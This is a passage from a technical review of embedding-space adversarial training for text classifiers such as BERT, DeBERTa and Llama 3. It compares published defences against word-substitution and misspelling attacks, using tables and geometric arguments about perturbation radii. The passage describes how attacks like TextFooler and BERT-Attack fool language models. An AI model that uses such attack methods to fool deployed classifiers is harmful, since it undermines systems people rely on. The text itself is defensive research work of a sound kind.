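where b is a small positive number, the flooding level. Suppose b is 0.1. A loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, and training lowers it as usual. A loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so training now pushes J₀ back up towards 0.1. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label, so the model has no incentive to become more certain than that on average. With flooding, the test loss under PGD stayed low and accuracy under PGD improved. At higher flooding levels, the models no longer fitted all the perturbed training texts, as the memorisation account predicts.

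Zhu and Rao then ran TextFooler on models trained with and without flooding, with b = 0.1 for the embedding methods. They used BERT on SST-2 and a newer model, DeBERTa-v3, on AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Training | BERT, SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa-v3, AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 4.1–7.5 | 12.6 | not reported |
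| FreeLB | 8.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.6 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.3 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

Flooding largely removed the overfitting under PGD but raised accuracy under TextFooler by at most three points, and it made TAVAT worse on both datasets. Zhu and Rao acknowledge a gap between resisting PGD and resisting word substitution. This gap supports the sceptics, because a model that is more robust inside the ball may still gain little against real text edits.

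The AG News results are harder for them to explain. Without flooding, all three embedding methods at least doubled DeBERTa-v3's accuracy under TextFooler, and better accuracy on ordinary articles cannot explain this. TAVAT lowered accuracy on ordinary articles from 93.1% to 91.9% but raised accuracy under attack by 13 points. Each result comes from a single training run, but the improvement is similar for all three methods.

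## The view that it works when perturbations are large enough or shaped like edits

FreeLB and TAVAT use settings chosen for accuracy on ordinary text. Perturbations that are larger, or that resemble an attacker's edits, might protect a model better. The best evidence for this comes from *Searching for an Effective Defender*, in which Li and colleagues attacked ten existing defences and FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB.

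### Eleven defences under one set of rules

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each defence on AG News and IMDB. They then ran three attacks directly on every model, using 1,000 test texts and the same limits on edits and queries. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of a text.

| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
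|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
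| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ came first in five of the six attack columns. Its clean accuracy was only about a point higher than ordinary BERT's, so better performance on ordinary text explains almost none of the improvement. Even standard FreeLB nearly tripled accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, where Altinisik and colleagues had found that PGD training made BERT easier to fool.

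The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and FreeLB 43.9%. Chance could explain this two-point gap on 1,000 texts. But FreeLB++ gained about 20 points over FreeLB against TextFooler and none against BERT-Attack, even though both attacks replace words.

With embedding perturbation, the defender also doesn't need to guess which synonyms an attacker will use. Li and colleagues gave the synonym-based defences a different word list from the attacker's. When they supplied the attacker's list instead, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, still below the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached without a list.

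With majority voting, SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, which would have put it ahead of FreeLB++. Li and colleagues set this result aside because voting pushes the reported probabilities close to 0 or 1. TextFooler uses drops in those probabilities to guide its search, so voting leaves it with little information, and a different kind of attack might still succeed.

### How FreeLB++ enlarges the search

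FreeLB++ drops the projection, so the perturbation can move far from the original embeddings. FreeLB usually takes two or three ascent steps, while FreeLB++ takes 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

The perturbation still has a maximum size. Each step has length α, so after t steps

$$\|\delta_t\|\;\le\;\|\delta_0\|+t\alpha$$

Without a projection to enforce a maximum radius, the number and size of the steps limit how much the perturbation can grow. With a step size of 0.03, for example, 30 steps can add at most 0.9 to the size of the starting noise.

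Li and colleagues tested the effect of the radius by restoring the projection at several sizes. These are the AG News results for FreeLB and PGD.

| Radius | FreeLB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | PGD: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
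| No limit | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

The last two rows are identical, presumably because the perturbations never reached a size of 1. Against TextFooler, a larger radius clearly helped both methods. PGD got most of its benefit at a radius of 0.1, while FreeLB needed a larger one. This may be because FreeLB, unlike PGD, also trains on the perturbations from its early steps, which are smaller and less harmful.

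They also varied the number of steps without a projection. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, then fell.

Li and colleagues explain these results by how much of the embedding space the training explores. A few steps cover only a small region around each text, which leaves the model vulnerable to a strong attack. Too many steps produce embeddings that no longer resemble the original text, and training on them damages the model.

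This explanation is plausible, but parts of the evidence don't fit. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack reportedly both increase with the radius, but FreeLB's clean accuracy fell slightly at the largest radius, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest at the smallest. If the explanation were right, exploring a larger region should improve resistance to both attacks. Adding steps makes the search both wider and more thorough, so the experiment on step counts can't show which change helped. Nobody checked whether the larger region contained the words that TextFooler substituted.

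The comparison with FreeLB also somewhat favours FreeLB++. Li and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical FreeLB radius, but Zhu and colleagues used a radius that small on only one of the nine GLUE tasks. The earlier defences used the settings from their original papers, which for FreeLB were tuned for GLUE, while FreeLB++ used a number of steps suited to this test.

### Moving some tokens further than others

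An attacker usually changes only a few words, while FreeLB limits just the total shift across the text. Li and Qiu (2020) designed *TAVAT* to move important tokens furthest and to reuse perturbations found earlier in training. FreeLB draws new noise for every batch, but a word like "perfect" means much the same in different reviews, so its harmful direction may be similar across them.

TAVAT keeps a perturbation vocabulary, a table that stores one shift for every token. It processes each batch as follows:

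1. **Look up the stored shifts.** Start each token's shift ηᵢ from its row in the table, and draw a random perturbation δ for the whole text, as FreeLB does.
2. **Run the model** on X + δ + η and store the parameter gradient.
3. **Move each token separately.** Take a step along that token's own gradient gᵢ, then multiply the result by a scaling index nᵢ.
4. **Apply the radius.** Shrink η if its total size exceeds the limit, and update δ in the usual way.
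5. **Save the shifts.** After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, write the new shifts into the table and update the model.

The update in step 3 is

$$\eta_i \leftarrow n_i\left(\eta_i+\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right),\qquad n_i=\frac{\|\eta_i\|}{\max_j\|\eta_j\|}$$

If three tokens have shifts of size 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, their scaling indices are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The scaling alone would change the sizes to 0.10, 0.025 and 0.004, so the perturbation soon falls mostly on a few tokens.

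Li and Qiu intended those to be the tokens with the largest gradients. But the update divides each gradient by its own length, so the gradient's size has no effect on ηᵢ. The largest shifts probably go to tokens whose gradients keep pointing the same way across steps and texts. TAVAT's perturbations therefore resemble edits in that they fall on a few positions, but they can move an embedding in any direction, not just towards another word.

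Most of the experiments measured clean accuracy. Li and Qiu report that TAVAT raised BERT-base's GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, but the scores they list for eight tasks support a smaller gain, averaging 80.0 for BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TAVAT. On the RTE development set, their version of FreeLB scored 70.0% and TAVAT 74.0%. TAVAT scored 73.0% without the perturbation vocabulary and 72.5% without the token-level limits.

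Another experiment suggests that the stored shifts improve the embeddings themselves. Li and Qiu added the finished perturbation vocabulary to BERT's embedding table and then fine-tuned the model normally. Its RTE score rose from 63.5% to 72.0%. Shifts learned on CoLA, a different task, raised it to 70.0%.

Li and Qiu ran only one attack, TextFooler on IMDB. Accuracy under attack rose from 13.6% to 15.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.9% to 98.9%, so the attack success rate fell only from 85.0% to 84.0%. (The 98.9% looks too high, since another of their tables gives TAVAT 95.7% on IMDB.) But the attack made almost twice as many queries to the model and had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. That may be why TAVAT did much better in Li and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could change only a tenth of the words in an IMDB review.

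### One long step and more epochs

Thirty ascent steps make training slow. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that most may be unnecessary. They computed perturbations for 1,000 IMDB reviews with one ascent step and with several, and more than 90% of the entries had the same sign in both cases. Perturbations of the same text in successive epochs also agreed on 77% to 97% of entries.

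Their method, fast adversarial training, therefore takes a single step and starts it in the direction that worked in the previous epoch:

$$\delta_0=\frac{u\odot\mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{N}},\qquad \delta=\delta_0+\epsilon\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\|g(\delta_0)\|}$$

Here δ′ is the text's perturbation from the previous epoch and N is the number of entries in the grid. The grid u contains random numbers between 0 and 0.05, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The step length ε is 0.2, and there is no projection.

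The starting point has a size of about 0.03, so the whole perturbation is about 0.2. This is smaller than FreeLB's mostly random perturbation on SST-2, but the harmful step is twice as long as FreeLB's. If the method works, the distance moved in a harmful direction may matter more than the total size.

Fast adversarial training needs two backward passes for each text, while PGD with five ascent steps needs six, so it can run for 30 epochs in the time PGD takes to run ten. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. QNLI is a GLUE task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Flooding-X is a form of flooding that doesn't use perturbations.

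| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| TAVAT | 27.6 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Flooding-X | 40.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| Fast, 10 epochs | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| Fast, 30 epochs | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

After 30 epochs, fast adversarial training had by far the best results, and clean accuracy was no lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. After ten epochs, it did no better than PGD on AG News and only slightly better on QNLI. Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, where it nearly matched fast adversarial training but took three times as much computation. So most of the gain came from training for longer. Starting from the previous epoch's direction added only 3.5 points on IMDB over a random start.

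Yang and colleagues did not report results for ordinary fine-tuning over 30 epochs, so it is unclear how much long training would help by itself. It could raise accuracy under TextFooler without making the model much more robust, because long training tends to push a model's probabilities towards 0% and 100%. That leaves TextFooler with less information to guide its search, as SAFER's voting does.

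They also copied most of the BERT baselines from the paper on Flooding-X. When they ran the baselines themselves, with RoBERTa on IMDB, fast adversarial training's lead was much smaller. It kept 74.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 66.8% for TAVAT and 14.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. These results are better evidence for embedding perturbation in general, since PGD and InfoBERT also scored 49.4% and 59.0%.

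The protection is weaker against two other attacks. GBDA, a white-box attack that can use the model's parameters and gradients, cut ordinary BERT to 0.4% accuracy on both IMDB and AG News, while BERT with fast adversarial training kept 46.8% and 26.5%. These are large improvements, but well below the 70.8% and 62.3% under TextFooler. On QNLI, Flooding-X beat fast adversarial training by 47.8% to 42.3% without perturbing anything. Against MAYA, which combines word substitution with rephrasing whole sentences, fast adversarial training raised accuracy on IMDB only from 4.3% to 8.8%.

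Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at a step length of 0.2, changed little between 0.1 and 0.4, and fell as the step length approached 1. Clean accuracy fell too, especially on QNLI. A perturbation can therefore be too large even when it is made in a single step, which fits Li and colleagues' account of what goes wrong with too many steps.

### Using gradients to choose real words

Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, went further and turned the perturbation into actual text. Their method, GenerAT, uses DeBERTa-v3, which comes with a smaller model called a generator. During DeBERTa-v3's pre-training, the generator filled in hidden words and the main model learned to spot which words were not the original ones. GenerAT puts both models to use in fine-tuning:

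1. **Find the harmful direction.** Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the embeddings.
2. **Hide some tokens** at random and add the harmful perturbation to the embeddings that the generator reads.
3. **Fill the gaps.** The generator samples a real token for each one. "I like this funny movie" might become "I enjoy this funny film".
4. **Train the classifier** on the original text, with a penalty if its prediction changes on the new version. It also has to label every token in the new version as original or replaced, which Zhao and Mao call perturbed token detection.

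The gradient still comes from the embedding space, but the classifier trains on text that someone could type. The method doesn't need to search over hundreds of candidate edits. But GenerAT doesn't check whether a replacement preserves the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, two questions about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station become a question about Mars and another about the "International Flight Station". The original questions are equivalent but the altered ones aren't, so penalizing the model for changing its answer would teach it something false.

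Zhao and Mao tested GenerAT on the development set of AdvGLUE, a collection of GLUE examples altered by various attacks. The accuracies below are all for DeBERTa-v3-large, averaged over five tasks.

| Training | AdvGLUE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9 |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 71.1 |
| Perturbed token detection | 73.7 |
| Both | 80.1 |

GenerAT improves on ordinary fine-tuning by 13.2 points. Zhao and Mao also list FreeLB at 40.7%, but that figure is for BERT-base, a much weaker model, so it is little evidence on whether real words work better than shifted embeddings. The detection task alone helped more than the gradient-guided replacements alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the model to notice words that don't belong, which FreeLB and similar methods don't do.

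### FreeLB++ on shorter texts

Formento and colleagues retested FreeLB++ with attack limits close to those of Li and colleagues. They compared it with training on TextFooler's outputs and with their own method, SemRoDe, which uses real text edits instead of embedding perturbations. SemRoDe attacks a tenth of the training texts, then trains BERT so that its final representations of the original and altered texts have similar distributions.

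The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack. In the second row, TextFooler's outputs have their own term in the training loss.

| Training | AG News: TextFooler | TextBugger | SST-2: TextFooler | TextBugger | Rotten Tomatoes: TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.4 | 41.4 | 11.4 | 2.8 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| TextFooler's outputs | 58.4 | 56.4 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
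| FreeLB++ | 52.8 | 51.6 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| SemRoDe, using TextFooler | 69.4 | 74.2 | 40.2 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

On AG News, FreeLB++ again greatly improved accuracy under TextFooler, and this time it also raised accuracy under BERT-Attack, from 45.8% to 54.8%. On SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, two sets of short film reviews, it added at most 5.4 points under TextFooler and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points, respectively. The model still had almost no defence against TextBugger.

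Li and colleagues tested only AG News and IMDB, where texts average 44 and 208 words, respectively. A news article usually contains many clues to its topic, so a model can rely on the remaining words when some are substituted. But the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single adjective. Training with larger perturbations can't easily solve this problem, because a model that ignored large changes to the adjective would also miss real changes in opinion.

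SemRoDe's results suggest that more robustness was possible on short reviews. SemRoDe was trained on TextFooler's edits, so its TextFooler scores are an unequal comparison, but it also did far better against TextBugger, which was not used in its training. It also trained faster than FreeLB++. On Rotten Tomatoes, SemRoDe took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to generate the altered texts, compared with almost 13 times for FreeLB++.

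Formento and colleagues also found that after about 30 steps of a FreeLB++ search, some embeddings had moved so far that the nearest token was a different one. When they mapped one perturbed news story back to text, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" had become "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". A long search can therefore reach other words, as a defence against word substitution presumably should, but those words need not be synonyms or even make sense. They found that training with so many steps that tokens often changed made the defence worse.

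However, their example is more extreme than ordinary FreeLB++ training. They report a step size of 5, so a single step would go well beyond the radius of 1, which Li and colleagues' perturbations apparently never reached.

### FreeLB on a larger model

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as a baseline on Llama 3 8B, a generative model with about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base. They kept FreeLB's original radius and took three ascent steps, so they tested FreeLB, not FreeLB++. They fine-tuned only about 0.1% of the model's parameters and attacked the models with a mixture of misspellings and word substitutions.

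The table shows accuracy in per cent. The geometric defence removes the most dominant direction from a text's internal representation before the model answers.

| Dataset | Clean: no defence | Clean: FreeLB | Attacked: no defence | Attacked: FreeLB | Attacked: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 | 76.3 |
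| CommonsenseQA | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 75.5 |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy on all four datasets, but it raised accuracy under attack on only two, FEVER and Social IQa. Only FEVER shows a clear gain in robustness. On Social IQa, most of the gain under attack reflects better clean accuracy, since the attacked model kept 79% of its clean accuracy with FreeLB and 77% without it. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB made the model much easier to fool.

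Some of these figures are unreliable. The undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack than without one, which an attack shouldn't cause. On FEVER, FreeLB's accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate against it should add up to 100% by the paper's definition, but they add up to 110%. If the success rate is the correct figure, FreeLB's accuracy under attack was about 57%, which is still more than twice the undefended model's.

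Abouzaid and colleagues also tested FreeLB on technical questions from fields outside the training data. On aerospace engineering, it raised clean accuracy from 49.0% to 62.5% but left accuracy under attack at about 45%. On climate science, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 34.2%. They attribute this limited transfer to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete edits in the attack.

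Their hybrid defence sends each question to one of three methods: the geometric defence, a check for unusually uncertain output, or a model trained to express uncertainty. It reached 80% to 94% accuracy under attack on the four main datasets, but those figures exclude the 81% to 97% of attacked questions that it declined to answer. The geometric defence and FreeLB both had to answer every question, so comparing them is fairer. The geometric defence beat FreeLB under attack on all four datasets.

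## Whether the perturbation ball contains real text edits

Zhu and colleagues' claim that FreeLB's adversary is "strictly stronger" than a text-based one is true only if the perturbation ball contains the text edits an attacker can make. They did not measure whether it does, but published measurements of BERT's embeddings allow an estimate.

### The size of a word substitution

Suppose an attacker replaces k of a text's n tokens, and each substitute is also a single token. The perturbation that reproduces this edit is zero in every row except the k changed ones. Each of those rows holds the new embedding v′ᵢ minus the old one vᵢ, so the size of the perturbation is

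$$\|\delta\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{changed}}\|v'_i-v_i\|^2}=\sqrt{k}\,d$$

if every substitute is at the same distance d from the word it replaces. The ball contains the edit only if √k·d is no larger than ε. Four substitutions need twice the radius of one.

Researchers often report cosine similarity instead of distance. Two vectors of equal length r with cosine similarity c are r√(2 − 2c) apart, and a text of n such vectors has a norm of r√n. If the radius is a fraction ρ of that norm, the ball contains the edit only if

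$$c\;\ge\;1-\frac{\rho^2 n}{2k}$$

Zhu and colleagues used a ball with a radius of 1% of the input's norm to check that the long searches in their loss-increase test converged. For a 30-token sentence, a ball of this size contains a single substitution only if the two words have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9985. For three substitutions, the minimum is 0.9995.

The table shows the radius that a 30-token sentence needs, as a share of the input's norm.

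| Similarity of old and new word | One substitution | Three substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9985 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.76 | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 31.6% |
| 0 (unrelated directions) | 25.8% | 44.7% |

A longer text has a larger norm, so a single substitution is smaller relative to it. But attackers tend to change more words in longer texts. If they replace a tenth of the tokens with others that have a similarity of 0.5 to the originals, the edit's size is 32% of the text's norm, whether the text has 30 tokens or 300.

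### Distances between words in BERT

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how far the words in BERT's embedding table are from their nearest neighbours and grouped the words by how often they appear in Wikipedia. The last column multiplies the distance by √3.

| Frequency rank | Average length | Average distance to three nearest neighbours | Radius for three such swaps |
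|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| 100–500 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.61 |
| 500–5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 2.01 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 2.25 |

FreeLB's radii on its eight main tasks range from 0.15 to 0.6, so the largest is smaller than every distance in the table. TextFooler changed about a sixth of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words, or roughly three words per review. Changing three words by a distance of 1.16 each requires a radius of 2.0, more than three times what FreeLB used for its film-review task.

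These distances favour FreeLB because they are measured to the nearest word of any kind, and the nearest synonym may be much farther away. If neighbouring word vectors have about the same length, the distances correspond to cosine similarities of roughly 0.55 to 0.67.

Synonyms are not similar enough either for a swap to fit inside the perturbation ball. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found an average cosine similarity of 0.76 between pairs of single words that human raters had given the top similarity score. That figure is for BERT's last layer, after the model has processed the words, not for the embeddings that FreeLB perturbs. But even at a similarity of 0.76, swapping one word in a 30-token sentence would require a perturbation of almost 13% of the input's norm.

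The comparison has two weaknesses. The distances are averages, so some pairs of words must be closer. Zhu and colleagues also tuned their radii for RoBERTa, whose embedding table may have a different scale. For a typical swap to fit inside FreeLB's largest ball, distances in RoBERTa's table would have to be about half those in BERT's, and about an eighth for the smallest ball. Abouzaid and colleagues' experiments have the same problem with scale, because they kept FreeLB's radii for Llama 3 8B.

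SMART and ALUM limit the largest single entry of the perturbation, so any number of words can change as long as each is close enough to its substitute. But two 768-dimensional embeddings at a distance of 0.77 must differ by at least 0.77/√768, or about 0.028, in some entry. That is nearly 2,800 times the radius of 0.00001 that both methods use.

### How far the search can move

Enlarging the ball doesn't help if the search can't reach the substitutes. As with FreeLB++, the number and length of the steps limit how far it can move. A projection doesn't change this, because it can't carry the perturbation farther from a starting point that is already inside the ball. After t steps of length α,

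$$\|\delta_t-\delta_0\|\;\le\;t\alpha$$

whatever the radius. FreeLB never trains on the result of its last step, so only K − 1 steps count. On its eight main tasks, they add up to between 0.05 and 0.2. For film reviews, the single step that counts has length 0.1. If it moved only one token, straight towards a substitute 1.16 away, it would cover 9% of the distance. If it moved all the tokens in a 30-token sentence equally, each would shift by just 0.018.

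The random start is larger, at about 0.35 for film reviews, but its direction is random. In a RoBERTa-large grid with 30 tokens and 1,024 entries per token, it typically moves the input only about 0.002 towards or away from any particular substitute.

FreeLB++ searches much farther, but its perturbations apparently never reached a size of 1 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Swapping one word for another typically requires a larger change than that, except for the most common words. Formento and colleagues took far longer steps and moved some embeddings enough to change their nearest token, though the new token was often unrelated to the original.

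### InfoBERT's limit on each word

In Wang and colleagues' definition of an attack, x′ is an "ε-bounded textual adversarial example" of a sentence x for a classifier F if both have n words and

$$F(x)=o(x)=o(x')\neq F(x'),\qquad \|t_i-t'_i\|_2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

where o(x) is the label a human would choose and tᵢ is the embedding of word i. The limit applies to each word separately, so an attacker may move all of them by ε at once. In a 30-word sentence, the total shift can then be as large as √30·ε.

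When Wang and colleagues train InfoBERT with FreeLB, they instead limit the total shift across the text to 0.2 or 0.3. If ε is also 0.3, the definition allows an attacker to move two words by 0.3 each, for a combined shift of 0.42, which is outside the training ball. Covering every attack in the definition would take a radius of 1.64 for a 30-word sentence. At the scale of BERT's embeddings, an ε of 0.3 would also exclude most real substitutions. An ε of 1.2 would include many of them, but covering even one substitution at that limit would take a radius of 1.2, four times the larger training radius.

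The definition also relies on people to judge which edits preserve the label, and they can be wrong. Wang and colleagues list as valid a TextFooler edit that changes "There is a boy in the water" to "There is a man in the water". The premise describes a young boy playing in the water, so it supports the first sentence but not the second. The model changed its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", which seems reasonable.

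### Edits that no radius covers

Inserting or deleting a token changes the number of rows in the grid, so no perturbation of any size can reproduce the edit. Adding an empty row to the shorter grid would make the shapes match, but the distance would be large because every later token would shift by one row. Deleting the fifth token of a 30-token sentence would change at least 25 rows. Even if each changed by only 1.16, the ball would need a radius of 5.8 to contain the edit, compared with a norm of about 6.7 for the whole sentence if its embeddings have length 1.22.

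Misspellings cause the same problem when they change how many tokens a word has, and so do many ordinary synonyms. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) used a collection of synonym and antonym pairs containing 9,405 different words, only 4,783 of which were single tokens in BERT. Replacing a single-token word with one of the others adds tokens to the text. If BERT splits "spotless" the way it splits "lossless", the edit that flipped "Perfect performance by the actor" is outside every perturbation ball.

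Exchanging the positions of two words keeps the number of tokens the same, so a large enough ball could contain the edit. But the exchange changes two rows of the input's embedding matrix, usually to the embeddings of unrelated words, so it needs a larger radius than replacing a word with a close synonym.

Dong and colleagues argue that misspellings, insertions, deletions and reorderings usually break spelling or grammar, so automatic checkers can detect them, while synonyms are hard to spot. This is a reason to worry less about these gaps and a fair defence of studying word substitution first. But it doesn't cover misleading sentences written in correct English, such as those Jia and Liang added to reading passages.

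### Points that the ball includes needlessly

If BERT's average distances held for every token, a ball of radius 0.6 would contain exactly one text, the original. Every perturbed input in FreeLB's training would then be a point that no text can produce.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that embedding perturbations may tend to stay on the data manifold, roughly the region where realistic inputs lie, but leave the analysis to future work. Findings by Li, Zhou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Less common words are farther from their neighbours, which they think leaves "holes" in the embedding space where meaning is poorly defined. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) found the same pattern of distances. Its method learns how much to perturb each word, and it perturbed rare words more than common ones. FreeLB uses a single radius for the whole text,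 so it can't make that distinction.

A larger ball would include some real substitutes, but also words with the opposite meaning. Luisto found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs have very similar distributions of cosine similarity in BERT's embedding table. Distance is also a weak guide to meaning in RoBERTa. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) compared the cosine similarities of RoBERTa's embeddings with human ratings of word similarity on four sets of word pairs, and found rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

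If "bad" is about as close to "good" as "great" is, the most harmful perturbation of "good" in a positive review probably moves it towards "bad". Training with a ball large enough to include "great" would then teach the model to ignore a real change of opinion.

People can also confuse the two kinds of similarity. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged whether pairs of words had the same meaning, and in a first trial many of them accepted pairs such as "good" and "bad". The researchers then added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context. TextFooler reduces this problem by choosing synonyms from "counter-fitted" vectors, which, unlike BERT's own embedding table, are designed to give synonyms a similarity near 1 and antonyms a similarity near 0.

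### Replacing the ball with a set of synonyms

Dong and colleagues' own method, ASCC, replaces the ball with the convex hull of a word's substitutes:

$$\mathrm{conv}\,S(u)=\Big\{\sum_j w_j\,v(s_j)\;:\;w_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j w_j=1\Big\}$$

S(u) contains the word u and its permitted substitutes sⱼ, each with embedding v(sⱼ). The hull is the smallest convex set that contains these embeddings, and it consists of all their weighted averages. Gradients can still guide a search through it. The hull for "good" can include "great" without "bad" being a permitted substitute.

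Most points in the hull are mixtures of several words, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the mixture weights towards a single word. In one experiment, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. Training on points that match no text therefore seems to improve robustness less than training on points closer to real words.

On IMDB, an LSTM trained with ASCC kept 79.0% accuracy under the Genetic attack, compared with 20.1% for Miyato-style training in a ball. For a convolutional network, the figures were 78.2% and 36.7%. These large differences are what one would expect if it matters whether the perturbations used in training include the attacker's edits.

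Li and colleagues' tests on BERT, which included ASCC and DNE, complicate this. DNE, the method from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), samples points from a similar hull and widens that hull during training to include neighbours of neighbours. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

| Training | Different synonym list from the attacker | Same list as the attacker |
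|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | does not use a list |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | does not use a list |

Access to the attacker's list raised ASCC's accuracy by 11 points and DNE's by 16, so coverage helps. But FreeLB++ did better than both with a perturbation ball that was apparently too small to contain most of TextFooler's edits. Something other than coverage must explain much of its robustness.

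### Robustness outside the ball

One plausible explanation is that training also makes the model less sensitive outside the ball. The *SMART* paper describes its smoothness penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, meaning how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Training reduces this sensitivity near each text, and the reduction may extend some way beyond the ball.

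Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%, or log-odds of 4, and an attacker finds a substitute 1.16 away in embedding space. If the log-odds fall by 5 for each unit of distance, they end at −1.8 and the correct label gets 14%. If training in a small ball has reduced that rate to 2, and the rate stays the same all the way to the substitute, the log-odds end at about 1.7 and the correct label still gets 84%, even though the substitute is far outside the ball.

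Li and colleagues' radius experiment fits this account, since FreeLB improved accuracy under TextFooler even with a radius of 0.01. A ball that small can hardly contain any substitutions, because the shortest average distance in BERT's table is 77 times its radius.

However, the training objective does not require the lower rate to continue outside the ball. Zhu and Rao found that the accuracy of their FreeLB and TAVAT models fell sharply when an attack moved embeddings farther than training had. Those attacks moved embeddings in the worst direction at every step, but a synonym need not lie in that direction. A model could therefore fail against PGD at a distance of 1 and still resist most real substitutions at the same distance.

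The argument that the embedding-space adversary is "strictly stronger" therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to word substitution, at least with FreeLB's published settings and embedding distances like BERT's. FreeLB may still provide some robustness, but it would have to come from the model's behaviour outside the region where it trained, and only attacks on real text can measure it.

### Measuring coverage directly

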